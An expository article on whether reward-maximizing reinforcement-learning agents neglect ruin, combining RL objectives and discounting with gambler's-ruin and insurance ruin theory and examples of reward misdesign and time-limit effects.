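# Why agents that maximize reward can be blind to ruin

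## Rewards, returns and ruin: what the claim says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer decides what it represents, such as parcels delivered, games won or the day's profit on a trading account. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and, in recent years, language models this way.

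One worry about such agents is ruin, a loss they cannot recover from. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate it with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step on the road. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone permanently destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

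Whether an agent that maximizes reward chooses the direct route depends on exactly what it maximizes, which takes a few definitions to specify.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Searching may reduce a high charge to low, or drain a battery that is already low. The robot earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs out, because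 somebody then has to rescue it.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. Since a run may have no end, the sum could be infinite, and so most designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number γ from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. The usual objective is then the expected discounted return:

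$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\gamma^3 R_4+\cdots\right]$$

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the symbol in front means the average over all runs the policy π can produce, each weighted by its probability. If γ is 0, only R₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call the agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

The sum splits into the next reward and everything after it. The expected return from the next state onward is the continuation value. An agent that maximizes the whole sum therefore considers both an action's immediate reward and the state it leads to. The effect of ruin appears almost entirely in the continuation value.

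The discount factor may not account for the danger of ruin, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Discounting by γ is mathematically the same as a constant chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process stops. That chance is the same whatever the agent does, so it misdescribes any case where the ending depends on the agent's state or actions. For example, it can represent the risk that lightning strikes a robot wherever it goes, but not a risk that depends on whether the robot walks into a crowd.

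An absorbing state is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Sutton and Barto use one to represent the end of a run, and it leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. An absorbing state need not be bad, since a robot that has found its way out of a maze is in one too.

### What counts as ruin

Ruin means entering an absorbing state that ends, or nearly ends, all further gain. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) takes the idea from probability theory and insurance, where a ruin problem is one with some chance of an unrecoverable loss. Its examples are a gambler who has lost a whole fortune and cannot return to the game, and an extinct species.

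A loss of any size is ruin if the agent cannot recover from it. When the can-collecting robot drains its battery, it loses three points, but this is only a setback because someone carries it back and it starts again with a full charge. Without rescuers, the same flat battery would be ruin, even though nothing about the search had changed. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built simulated robot tasks around this contrast. In one task, a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table, and any object that goes over falls out of reach. A second version has a shelf just below the edge that catches the object where the arm can still get it. Objects went over equally often in both versions. Among agents that had to carry on without anyone resetting the scene, the share of runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10 to 95 percent as the goals moved closer to the edge,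 but stayed at zero when the shelf was there.

Ruin also differs from variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter. An agent that earns either nothing or 200 points each day on a coin flip has a very variable income, but it faces no risk of ruin as long as it can always play again the next day. A machine that wears itself out on a fixed schedule is certain to be ruined, even though its outcomes have almost no variance. A bad average is different from ruin too, since the delivery robot's safe route has the worse average per trip but is the one that lets the robot keep working.

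The danger at a given step often depends on how the agent got there, which is called path-dependent exposure. For the can-collecting robot, searching on a high charge carries no risk of a flat battery, but searching on a low charge does, and earlier searches ran the charge down. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so Sutton and Barto require the state to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Path dependence is therefore manageable if the designer includes the battery charge, or the gambler's remaining money, in the state. If the designer leaves out the charge, the robot treats every search as the same action with the same intermediate level of danger, and it can't learn to search only when charged.

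### The claim, and three things it can mean

The claim that reward-maximizing agents are blind to ruin has two premises. The first is that the agent maximizes expected reward. The second is that ruin is rare at each step, or reduces reward only a little at the step where it happens. Together, these premises are supposed to imply that maximizing expected reward does not steer the agent away from ruin.

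The premise about expectations is hard to dispute, since it is close to a definition of the field. The premise about rarity fits many real hazards, including the crowd, although small risks add up when the agent takes them repeatedly. The inference is the weak point, because an expectation includes every possible outcome. It gives a rare disaster a small weight, but if the loss is large enough, the disaster can still determine which action has the highest expected reward. The size of the loss depends on which rewards the expectation covers, and the phrase "maximizing reward per step" leaves that open. It could mean the next reward, the expected sum of rewards, or the average reward per step over the long run. These are different objectives. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, defines sums over a fixed number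 of steps, discounted sums and long-run averages separately, and treats them with partly different mathematics.

The claim mostly holds for a myopic agent, one that maximizes only its next reward. If we treat each trip as one step, a myopic delivery robot that is destroyed in the crowd loses only that trip's points under its objective, which ignores all the deliveries it will never make. The comparison of 89 points with 80 is of this kind, so it supports the claim about myopic agents but does not by itself show anything about agents that maximize a sum of rewards. Even for a myopic agent, the claim depends on its premise about the penalty for ruin, because a designer can attach a heavy penalty to the step on which ruin occurs.

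Myopic training is used in practice. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe the training of language models on human preferences as a decision problem with a single step. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. The response's later consequences can affect the score only if the rater, or the model that stands in for the rater, anticipated them. For newer agentic training, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps, Zhang and colleagues give the objective as a discounted sum of rewards.

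The claim does not hold as stated for an agent that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Ruin cuts off the agent's future rewards, and the continuation value reflects that loss without an added penalty. In a standard exercise that Sutton and Barto describe, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets one point for every step the pole stays up. Its return is the number of steps until failure, so it does best by delaying failure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, in a broader class of problems where reward stops at failure, a constant reward per step is already an incentive to survive.

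The most direct evidence against the claim comes from Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*. Chen computed the best policy for an agent with no built-in risk aversion that repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and that can fall into a catastrophic state it can't leave. In settings where both actions move the agent away from the catastrophe on average, and the risky one moves it farther, the best policy is still to choose the safe action near the catastrophe. A simple learning program that wasn't given the probabilities found much the same policy.

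That is not a guarantee. When both actions lose ground on average, Chen's agent gambles near the catastrophe, because ruin is coming anyway and a lucky win postpones it. The sign of the rewards also matters. Designers often subtract one point per step from a maze-running robot's score so that it hurries to the exit. If falling down a shaft also ended the run, with no further penalty, the robot would have a reason to jump, because that would stop the deductions.

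How the long-run average treats ruin depends on whether the agent can avoid it. If the delivery robot can work forever on the safe route, an average-maximizing agent will take that route, because the direct route yields a finite number of deliveries over endless time, which averages to zero. Dewanto and Gallagher note that when a problem always ends in a zero-reward absorbing state, the average is zero for every policy. So if every policy eventually ends in ruin, the average is the same whether ruin comes tomorrow or in a hundred years.

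Theorists have often excluded such cases by assumption. Belomestny and colleagues, who study average reward, assume that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern, wherever it starts. A robot that could either work forever or lie wrecked forever violates that assumption. Yu and Heidt (2026) drop this assumption in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. They separate problems in which the agent can always undo a mistake from those in which a choice may commit it permanently to a worse future, as when a risky route damages its components beyond repair. In problems of the second kind, the best achievable average can depend on where the agent starts, and Yu and Heidt think that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions belongs in this category. The long-run average is also still an expectation over many possible runs, which can mislead when gains compound.

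### Three ways of failing to avoid ruin

An agent may fail to avoid ruin because its objective leaves out the loss, because the objective includes the loss but other things outweigh it, or because the agent never encountered ruin in training. The agent's behavior can look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

An agent that maximizes reward doesn't account for losses that its reward leaves out. A trading agent scored only on today's profit will sell insurance against a market crash, because the premium arrives today and the crash would come later. Scoring the agent over a longer horizon would help, as would a penalty on the day of the sale.

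An agent can also count the loss in full and accept it. A delivery robot that discounts the future steeply may include every delivery it stands to lose and still prefer the few minutes saved by taking the crowded street. If the rewards and the discount factor express what the designer cares about, the robot is doing its job, and a robot that tolerated no risk would never leave the depot. Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of weighing for ruin. They argue that harm that lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can balance even a tiny chance of it. A standard agent cannot represent that view. With limited rewards and a discount factor below 1, all the reward it could ever lose adds up to a finite number, and for any finite loss there is a probability small enough to make the gamble worthwhile. However, Taleb and colleagues apply their argument to harm to society as a whole, and leave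 individuals to decide whether to risk everything they own.

An agent can also have a good objective but a gap in its experience. A robot arm that learned its job on a table with a raised rim has never seen a cup go over the edge, so it may treat an open edge like any other stretch of table. Changing the discount factor doesn't help with that, and neither does the usual advice to explore more. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. A common version of this strategy is optimism, which favours actions whose results are still uncertain. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, objects that optimism relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes. After ruin there are no later gains,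 and the agent has no chance to use what the mistake taught it.

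## How small risks add up: the mathematics of ruin

The delivery robot on the direct route has a 99 percent chance of surviving any one trip. If the danger on each trip is independent of the others, its chance of surviving two trips is 0.99 × 0.99. In general, an agent that faces a probability p of ruin at every step survives n steps with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The robot's chance of survival is 37 percent after 100 trips and less than 1 percent after 500. Cutting the risk per trip, p, to a tenth only delays the decline, since the chance of survival still falls to 37 percent after 1,000 trips. As long as p stays above some fixed positive level, the chance of survival shrinks toward zero as the number of trips grows.

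An agent can have a real chance of surviving forever only if the risk shrinks quickly enough. If the robot could halve its risk after every trip, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and so on, the risks would add up to 2 percent, and the robot would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever.

Survival also depends on whether the risks of different trips are independent. Suppose half of all robots work in a city with no danger and half in a city where each trip carries a 2 percent risk. The average risk per trip is still 1 percent, but about 57 percent of the robots survive 100 trips, because all the losses occur in one city.

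### The gambler's ruin

The risk of ruin can shrink as a gambler gets richer, because a richer gambler can absorb more losses. The classic model of this is the gambler's ruin problem, which goes back to a 1656 letter from Blaise Pascal to Pierre de Fermat. In one version, a gambler starts with N units of money and repeatedly bets one unit, stopping only when the money is gone. Each bet wins one unit with probability p, which now stands for the chance of winning, and loses one unit with probability q = 1 − p.

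To find the probability of ruin, let r be the probability that the gambler's money ever falls one unit below its present level. The next bet loses with probability q, and the money has then fallen by one unit. With probability p the bet wins, and the money must then fall by two units, which means falling by one unit twice. Therefore

$$r=q+p\,r^2$$

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. If the bets favour the gambler, the right one is q/p, since r = 1 would mean that the money is certain to sink below every level, although it grows on average. To lose everything, the gambler has to fall by one unit N times, so the probability of ruin is

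$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^N$$

With a 51 percent chance of winning, each bet gains 2 percent of the stake on average. If the gambler stakes a tenth of the starting bankroll each time, N is 10 and the probability of ruin is about 67 percent. With stakes of a hundredth, N is 100 and it is about 1.8 percent. The odds are the same in both cases and only the size of the stake differs, so a positive expected gain does not guarantee survival.

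A gambler who maximizes expected winnings would choose the larger stake over the safer, smaller one. Over a long series of bets, the larger stake has more than three times the expected profit, because the third of gamblers who survive win ten times as much per bet. That average includes every bankruptcy, but the survivors' winnings outweigh those losses.

Even favourable bets can lead to certain ruin. Suppose a gambler raises the stake to a tenth of the bankroll whenever the bankroll reaches a new high, but never lowers the stake after a loss. Ten losses in a row will then always take everything, and anyone who plays long enough will eventually lose ten times in a row.

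If the bets are fair or unfavourable, ruin is certain at any fixed stake, and a smaller stake only delays it. Song (2026), in *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle*, simulated blackjack players who started with 10,000 units and played 5,000 hands at a slight average loss. None of the 30 runs with a one-unit stake ended in bankruptcy, while 13 of the 30 runs with a 100-unit stake did. These are small samples, but as Song also explains, a larger stake raises the risk because multiplying the stake by some number has the same effect on the chance of ruin as dividing the bankroll by that number.

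### An insurer's capital

Insurers face a similar problem, except that their losses vary in size and arrive at random times. Actuaries study it with the Cramér–Lundberg model, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 and the mathematician Harald Cramér later developed. *Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011) builds the model from a few parts.

The insurer starts with capital u. Customers pay premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, on average λ of them per unit of time, and the chance of a claim in the next moment is always the same, whatever has happened before. The sizes of the claims, X₁, X₂ and so on, are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ. If N(t) claims have arrived by time t, the insurer's surplus is

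$$U(t)=u+ct-\left(X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_{N(t)}\right)$$

Ruin happens when the surplus first drops below zero. Premiums only add to the surplus, so ruin can happen only when a claim occurs.

On average, the insurer pays out λμ per unit of time. The safety loading θ is the proportion by which the premium rate c exceeds this amount, so c = (1 + θ)λμ. A loading of 0.2 means the insurer collects 20 percent more than it expects to pay. The lecture notes *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* explain why the loading has to be positive. With a negative loading, the surplus drifts downward, and ruin is certain however much capital the insurer starts with. With a loading of zero, the surplus has no drift, but random swings eventually carry it below any level, so ruin is still certain.

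With a positive loading, the surplus tends to grow, so the risk of ruin is highest early on and the insurer has some chance of surviving forever. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo show that an insurer with no starting capital is ruined with probability λμ/c, the ratio of expected claims to premium income, however claim sizes vary around their mean. At a loading of 0.2, this probability is 83 percent, even though the insurer expects a profit every year.

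### The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's bound

The benefit of starting capital depends on the adjustment coefficient, R, which combines the loading and the distribution of claims into one measure of safety.

Between one claim and the next, the insurer collects some premiums and then pays a claim. Let Z be the claim minus those premiums, which is the insurer's net loss over that stretch. A positive loading makes Z negative on average. The adjustment coefficient is the positive number R for which

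$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{RZ}\right]=1$$

If R were zero, the average on the left side would be 1. Raising R slightly brings the average below 1, because Z is negative on average. Raising R further gives more weight to the rare stretches with a large loss, until the average rises above 1 again. An agent with exponential utility weights its losses in the same way.

Lundberg's bound follows from tracking the quantity e^(−R × surplus). It is small when the insurer is rich, equals 1 when the surplus is zero, and is greater than 1 after ruin. It starts at e^(−Ru). Each stretch multiplies it by e^(RZ), which averages 1, so its expected value never changes. Now stop the process at ruin or after n claims, whichever comes first. The expected value is still e^(−Ru). Every run that ended in ruin contributes more than 1 to this average, and the other runs contribute something positive, so the probability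 of ruin within n claims cannot be greater than e^(−Ru). This holds for every n, and therefore the probability ψ(u) that the insurer is ever ruined satisfies

$$\psi(u)\le e^{-Ru}$$

Each additional unit of capital thus lowers the bound by the same factor.

For some distributions, there is also an exact formula. The simplest case is exponential claims, where most claims are small and the share of claims larger than x falls by a constant factor for every unit added to x. *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) gives the formula for this case:

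$$\psi(u)=\frac{\lambda\mu}{c}\,e^{-Ru},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\mu}-\frac{\lambda}{c}$$

Take a loading of 0.2 and a mean claim of 1. Then R is 1/6, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Starting capital, in mean claims | Exact probability of ruin | Lundberg's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

The bound is close to the exact value throughout, which makes it useful when there is no exact formula.

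Claim size matters for the insurer as stake size does for the gambler. Suppose the insurer with a capital of 20 switches to a business with half as many claims, each twice as large on average. Its premiums and expected payments stay the same, but R falls by half and the probability of ruin rises from 3 to 16 percent. Halving the loading to 0.1 instead would raise the probability to 15 percent.

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo also find that when a well-capitalized insurer is ruined, it has almost always gone through a long bad period, as if claims had followed a worse distribution. In the example with a capital of 20, their formulas give a period in which claims are 20 percent more frequent and 20 percent larger than normal. The insurer runs out of money after roughly the time in which it would normally expect 83 claims. Because it loses money at a steady rate, somebody watching the accounts could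 see the ruin coming.

### Heavy tails

Lundberg's bound fails if very large claims are too common. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, use the standard definition: a distribution of claims is heavy-tailed if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{sX}\right]=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

Claims are light-tailed if the average of e^(sX), where X is the size of a claim, is finite for some positive s. Exponential claims are an example. When claims are heavy-tailed, the probability of a huge claim falls so slowly that this average is infinite for every positive s. The equation that defines R then has no positive solution, so there is no exponential bound on the probability of ruin.

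Heavy tails occur in ordinary insurance. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) notes that insurers model car claims with the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Klüppelberg, in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Levy Insurance Risk Processes*, calls heavy-tailed models quite realistic, given the very large claims insurers have faced.

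Most of the theory concerns a class of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. For these, the probability that n claims add up to more than some enormous amount is about n times the probability that a single claim exceeds it. So when the total is enormous, one claim is almost always responsible. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) contrasts this with the usual case, in which small shocks build up into a large one. An insurer with subexponential claims may therefore look healthy until a single claim ruins it.

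There is a formula for the probability of ruin in this case too, which becomes accurate as capital grows. Sakuma and Tashiro (2026), in *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model*, start from it:

$$\psi(u)\approx\frac{\lambda\mu}{c-\lambda\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}\int_u^\infty P(X>x)\,dx$$

The fraction in front is 1/θ. The rest is the share of the insurer's expected costs that comes from the part of each claim above u. If another company agreed to pay that part of every claim, it would take over this share of the expected costs.

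Suppose the mean claim is again 1 and the loading 0.2, but claims are heavy-tailed, with a probability of (1 + x/2)⁻³ of exceeding x. With capital of 1,000 mean claims, the probability of ruin is about 2 in 100,000. With exponential claims, it would be less than 1 in 10⁷². To make ruin a hundred times less likely, the insurer with exponential claims needs about 28 mean claims of extra capital, however much it already has. The insurer with heavy-tailed claims must increase its capital about tenfold.

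A company whose capital falls slightly below zero may be able to carry on, for instance if regulators give it time to raise money. Sakuma and Tashiro studied rules under which the chance of survival depends on the size of the deficit. With light-tailed claims, such a rule lowers the probability of ruin by a roughly constant factor, because the deficit tends to be moderate. For example, with exponential claims the average deficit equals the mean claim. With subexponential claims, the rule makes almost no difference to a well-capitalized insurer, provided that very deep deficits are always fatal, because the claim that ruins such an insurer is usually so large that no grace period would help.

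### What the model leaves out

The Cramér–Lundberg model simplifies by assuming that claims are independent of each other, that the insurer knows how often they arrive and how large they are, and that the business never changes. Dropping any of these assumptions can make ruin much more likely while leaving the averages unchanged.

A model that treats claims as independent leaves out clusters. A hailstorm damages thousands of cars at once, so an insurer receives in a single day claims that the model would spread over months. Klinge and Schmeck represent this by letting the clock that governs claims occasionally jump forward, which bundles many claims into one. They slow the clock between jumps to keep the expected total the same, so an insurer that set its premiums by expected claims would charge the same with or without bundling. They prove that when both versions are light-tailed, bundling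 always lowers the adjustment coefficient, and that it can also turn light tails into heavy ones. In their worked example, every individual claim is exponentially distributed, but the bundles have a heavy tail, and the probability of ruin falls only like u^(−ε) as the starting capital u grows, where ε can be any positive number. At ε = 0.5, an insurer would have to multiply a large capital by 100 to make ruin ten times less likely.

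These calculations assume known distributions, but the insurer may have misjudged its own business. Suppose the insurer with exponential claims and a capital of 20 expects one claim per unit of time, but the true rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. Its probability of ruin is 0.5 percent at the lower rate and 17 percent at the higher one, so the average is about 9 percent instead of 3. The robots in two cities did better on average than the formula for a uniform danger predicted, but the insurer does worse. Its probability of ruin at the expected rate is only 3 percent, so a lower rate can reduce it by at most 3 percentage points, while a higher rate can raise it by much more.

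Sakuma and Tashiro prove that when claims are light-tailed and capital is large, the highest possible claim rates account for nearly all of the probability of ruin. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true rate is so high that claims use up all the premiums, the probability of ruin is at least 10 percent, and no amount of capital will lower it below that. Past data may not be enough to tell whether the true rate is that high, especially if the largest claims have yet to happen.

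Rates can also change over time. In *A ruin model with a resampled environment* (2019), Constantinescu, Delsing and colleagues let the claim rate and other features of the business switch at random moments, as they might when the weather, the economy or government policy changes. They found that an insurer that puts long-run averages into the standard model typically underestimates its risk of ruin by a wide margin. A long spell of bad conditions can exhaust its capital before better conditions return.

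The model of a fixed business assumes that the insurer's capital earns no interest. *On integral equations in the ruin theory with risky investments* (2026) points out that insurers may invest their reserves and are even legally obliged to. If they invest in a risky asset such as a stock index, the probability of ruin falls at best like a power of the starting capital, even when claim sizes are exponentially distributed. The investments produce the slow decline that otherwise comes from heavy-tailed claims.

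Risky investment can also make ruin certain. *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous* (2015) recounts a result about an insurer that invests its whole reserve in an asset with average return a and volatility σ, a measure of how much the price swings. If 2a/σ² is less than 1, the insurer is certain to be ruined, however far its premiums exceed its expected claims. An asset that gains an average of 5 percent a year with a volatility of 40 percent meets this condition. The insurer could avoid certain ruin by keeping less than 62.5 percent of its reserve in that asset.

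The best share to invest is often much lower than that, and formulas that assume large capital can overstate it. *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments* (Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva, 2026) gives an exact solution for exponential claims and a constant invested share. For an insurer with capital of 35 mean claims, minimizing the large-capital approximation of the ruin probability would put 54 percent of the reserve in the risky asset, while the exact solution puts the best share at 24 percent. The approximation is correct in the limit of large capital, but at moderate volatility it becomes reliable only when capital far exceeds about eight years of premiums. Insurers typically hold one or two years' worth.

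The insurer in the model keeps all its profits, which is why its risk of ruin falls over time. Real companies pay dividends, and one that always pays out any capital above a fixed ceiling is certain to be ruined eventually, because its capital can never grow large enough to survive every bad run of claims.

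## What the next reward counts and what the sum counts

A gambler's chance of ruin depends on how much they stake, and an insurer's depends on how much capital it holds. An agent that learns from rewards makes such choices itself, and whether it accounts for ruin depends on how much of the future its objective includes.

### The delivery robot's choice

If the delivery robot earns nothing for a trip on which it is destroyed, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points, compared with 80 for the safe route. A myopic robot therefore always takes the direct route.

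Now suppose the robot maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, and each trip counts g times as much as the one before. On the direct route, the first trip is worth 89.1 points. The robot has a 99 percent chance of surviving to make the second, which is therefore worth 89.1 × 0.99g today, and so on. Adding up all the trips gives

$$V_{\text{direct}}=\frac{89.1}{1-0.99g},\qquad V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{80}{1-g}$$

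The direct route has the higher value only if g is below about 0.919. At g = 0.9 it is worth 817 points, against 800 for the other route, but at g = 0.95 it is worth 1,497 against 1,600.

The same result follows from comparing what the robot gains and loses. Going direct gains 9.1 points today and loses 1 percent of everything that comes later, so it is the better choice only if everything later is worth less than 910 points.

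Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce an argument against maximizing expected value. But when many trips lie ahead, the expected sum is already higher on the safe route. Over 100 trips without discounting, it is 8,000 points, compared with about 5,650 on the direct route. The problem in this example is the short horizon, not the averaging. Their argument is stronger for gambles whose gains compound, where maximizing even long-run expected value can mean taking a bet that almost always ends badly.

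A horizon can also be shorter than it looks because programmers usually apply the discount to each time step rather than each trip. The direct route takes half as many steps, so the robot makes deliveries twice as fast. With a discount per step, the safe route is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.9992. At 0.99, a common setting, the direct route is worth about twice as much as the safe one.

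### Caution next to a catastrophe

The delivery robot faces the same danger on every trip. In the model that Chen studied, the danger depends on how close the agent already is to ruin. The state S is the agent's distance from a catastrophe at zero, and its reward at each step is the distance it gains or loses. The best policy comes from a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available total of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state:

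$$V(S)=\max\Big\{a+\gamma V(S+a),\;\; p\,[w+\gamma V(S+w)]+(1-p)\,[-l+\gamma V(S-l)]\Big\}$$

The agent can take a safe action, which moves it by a fixed amount a, or a risky action, which gains w with probability p and otherwise loses l. Once S reaches zero or less, the agent stays there permanently, and V takes a fixed value, either zero or a penalty.

In Chen's main example, the safe action gains 1. The risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and the catastrophe carries a penalty of 100. Without that penalty, a myopic agent would gamble everywhere. The best policy for the sum is to play safe in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, the only ones from which one loss would be fatal, and to gamble everywhere else.

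The agent is this cautious because a catastrophe means both losing its future rewards and taking a penalty. Far from danger, those future rewards are worth 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102 points, so the penalty roughly doubles what the agent loses in a catastrophe. Without the penalty, the same equation gives a riskier policy. An agent 10 units from the catastrophe needs 21 safe steps to get clear of it, and by then the discount has removed two thirds of the value of what follows, so gambling immediately is better than waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss of future rewards would be enough to keep the agent cautious in all 30 states, even without the penalty.

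The catastrophe affects the value of the agent's position even from far away. In another version of the example, with the same probabilities and the same ratio of loss to gain, Chen found that losing a gamble lowers the value of a distant agent's position about 2.23 times as much as winning raises it, although the loss is only 1.25 times as large as the win. If the loss and the win were the same size, the drop in value would still be 2.14 times the rise. An agent that simply adds up its expected rewards can therefore seem to strongly dislike losses.

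In the 495 variants that Chen solved, the best policy near the catastrophe was to play safe when both actions gained ground on average and to gamble when both lost ground. In one example where both lose ground, the safe action loses 16 each time, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000 points. In the 16 states nearest to it, one safe step leads to that penalty, and the best policy is to gamble. A win postpones the penalty, and each step of delay discounts it by 5 percent, which is worth far more than the extra two points the gamble loses on average. So even an enormous penalty does not make an agent cautious if it cannot escape ruin, because the penalty only makes delay more valuable.

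Chen's learning program was not given the probabilities. It used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. After 500,000 episodes, the learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example. But the program started each episode at a random distance from the catastrophe, chose its actions at random half the time, and got a fresh start after every disaster. The result shows that an agent can learn caution from this objective if it experiences ruin many times, which a single robot on a real street cannot do. The model is also very simple, with one dimension, two actions and one boundary.

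### Ruin at a price

A designer who thinks the future counts for too little can add a penalty for ruin. For the delivery robot, a penalty of more than 910 points would make even a myopic agent choose the safe route. If the risk in the crowd were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 9,900 points. With any fixed penalty, the agent will still risk ruin whenever the gain is large enough or the risk small enough.

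Designers often set the penalty for ruin too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions that researchers had used to train self-driving cars in simulation. For nine of the published functions, they could compare a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher score.

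They then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed journey scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −C. Driving is worth the risk as long as the probability q of a crash satisfies

$$(1-q)\times 100-q\,C>0$$

If C is 900, the agent accepts a crash on up to one journey in ten. To make it refuse any risk above one in a million, the designer would have to set C at about 100 million. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, an agent would accept crashing 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

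A low crash penalty can help early in training, when the agent crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true level as the agent improves. They object to keeping the penalty low permanently, because a penalty low enough to encourage early exploration also makes crashes acceptable after the agent has learned to drive well.

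A penalty on every step can make ruin attractive, as it did for the maze robot. With a deduction of one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 points. An agent with no prospect of finishing will therefore end the run in any way that loses it fewer than 100 points. Suppose the maze robot loses 50 points if it falls down the shaft, and gets no bonus for finding the exit. If the exit is 50 steps away, the robot loses about 40 points in total by walking there, so it walks. If the exit is 200 steps away, it would lose about 87, so it jumps. A robot that hasn't discovered the exit has an even stronger reason to jump.

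Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a general version of this point in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They model death as a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives zero reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some alternative has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

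Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks its own death. In a task that never ends, the subtraction makes no difference because it lowers the value of every policy equally. Here, death stops the deductions, which designers who rescale rewards for convenience can easily overlook.

### Time limits, resets and hidden exposure

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can still have a short horizon if its run is about to end. Suppose the delivery robot has a fixed number of trips to make and adds up its points without discounting. It takes the safe route when it has 12 or more trips left, including the present one. It takes the direct route on each of the last 11 trips, because the deliveries remaining after that trip are worth less than 910 points. Over those 11 trips, the total risk of destruction is about 10 percent.

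In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues reduce the problem to two states. The agent can wait in the first state and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn one point. The second state is a trap where the agent loses one point at every later step. If the run stops after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the run ends before the agent loses any points.

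Trained agents do find such policies. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far forward as it could within a time limit, and included the remaining time in its state. It learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward at the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued.

If the task ends at that moment, nothing is wrong with the dive. It is a problem when the designer wants a robot that hops indefinitely and imposes the time limit only to vary its practice. Many learning programs treat the time limit like any other ending and count no reward after it. Pardo and colleagues recommend that when a run reaches the time limit, the program add its own estimate of the reward that would have followed, and that it count zero only when the robot has fallen. With this correction, a robot that had practised in runs of only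 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

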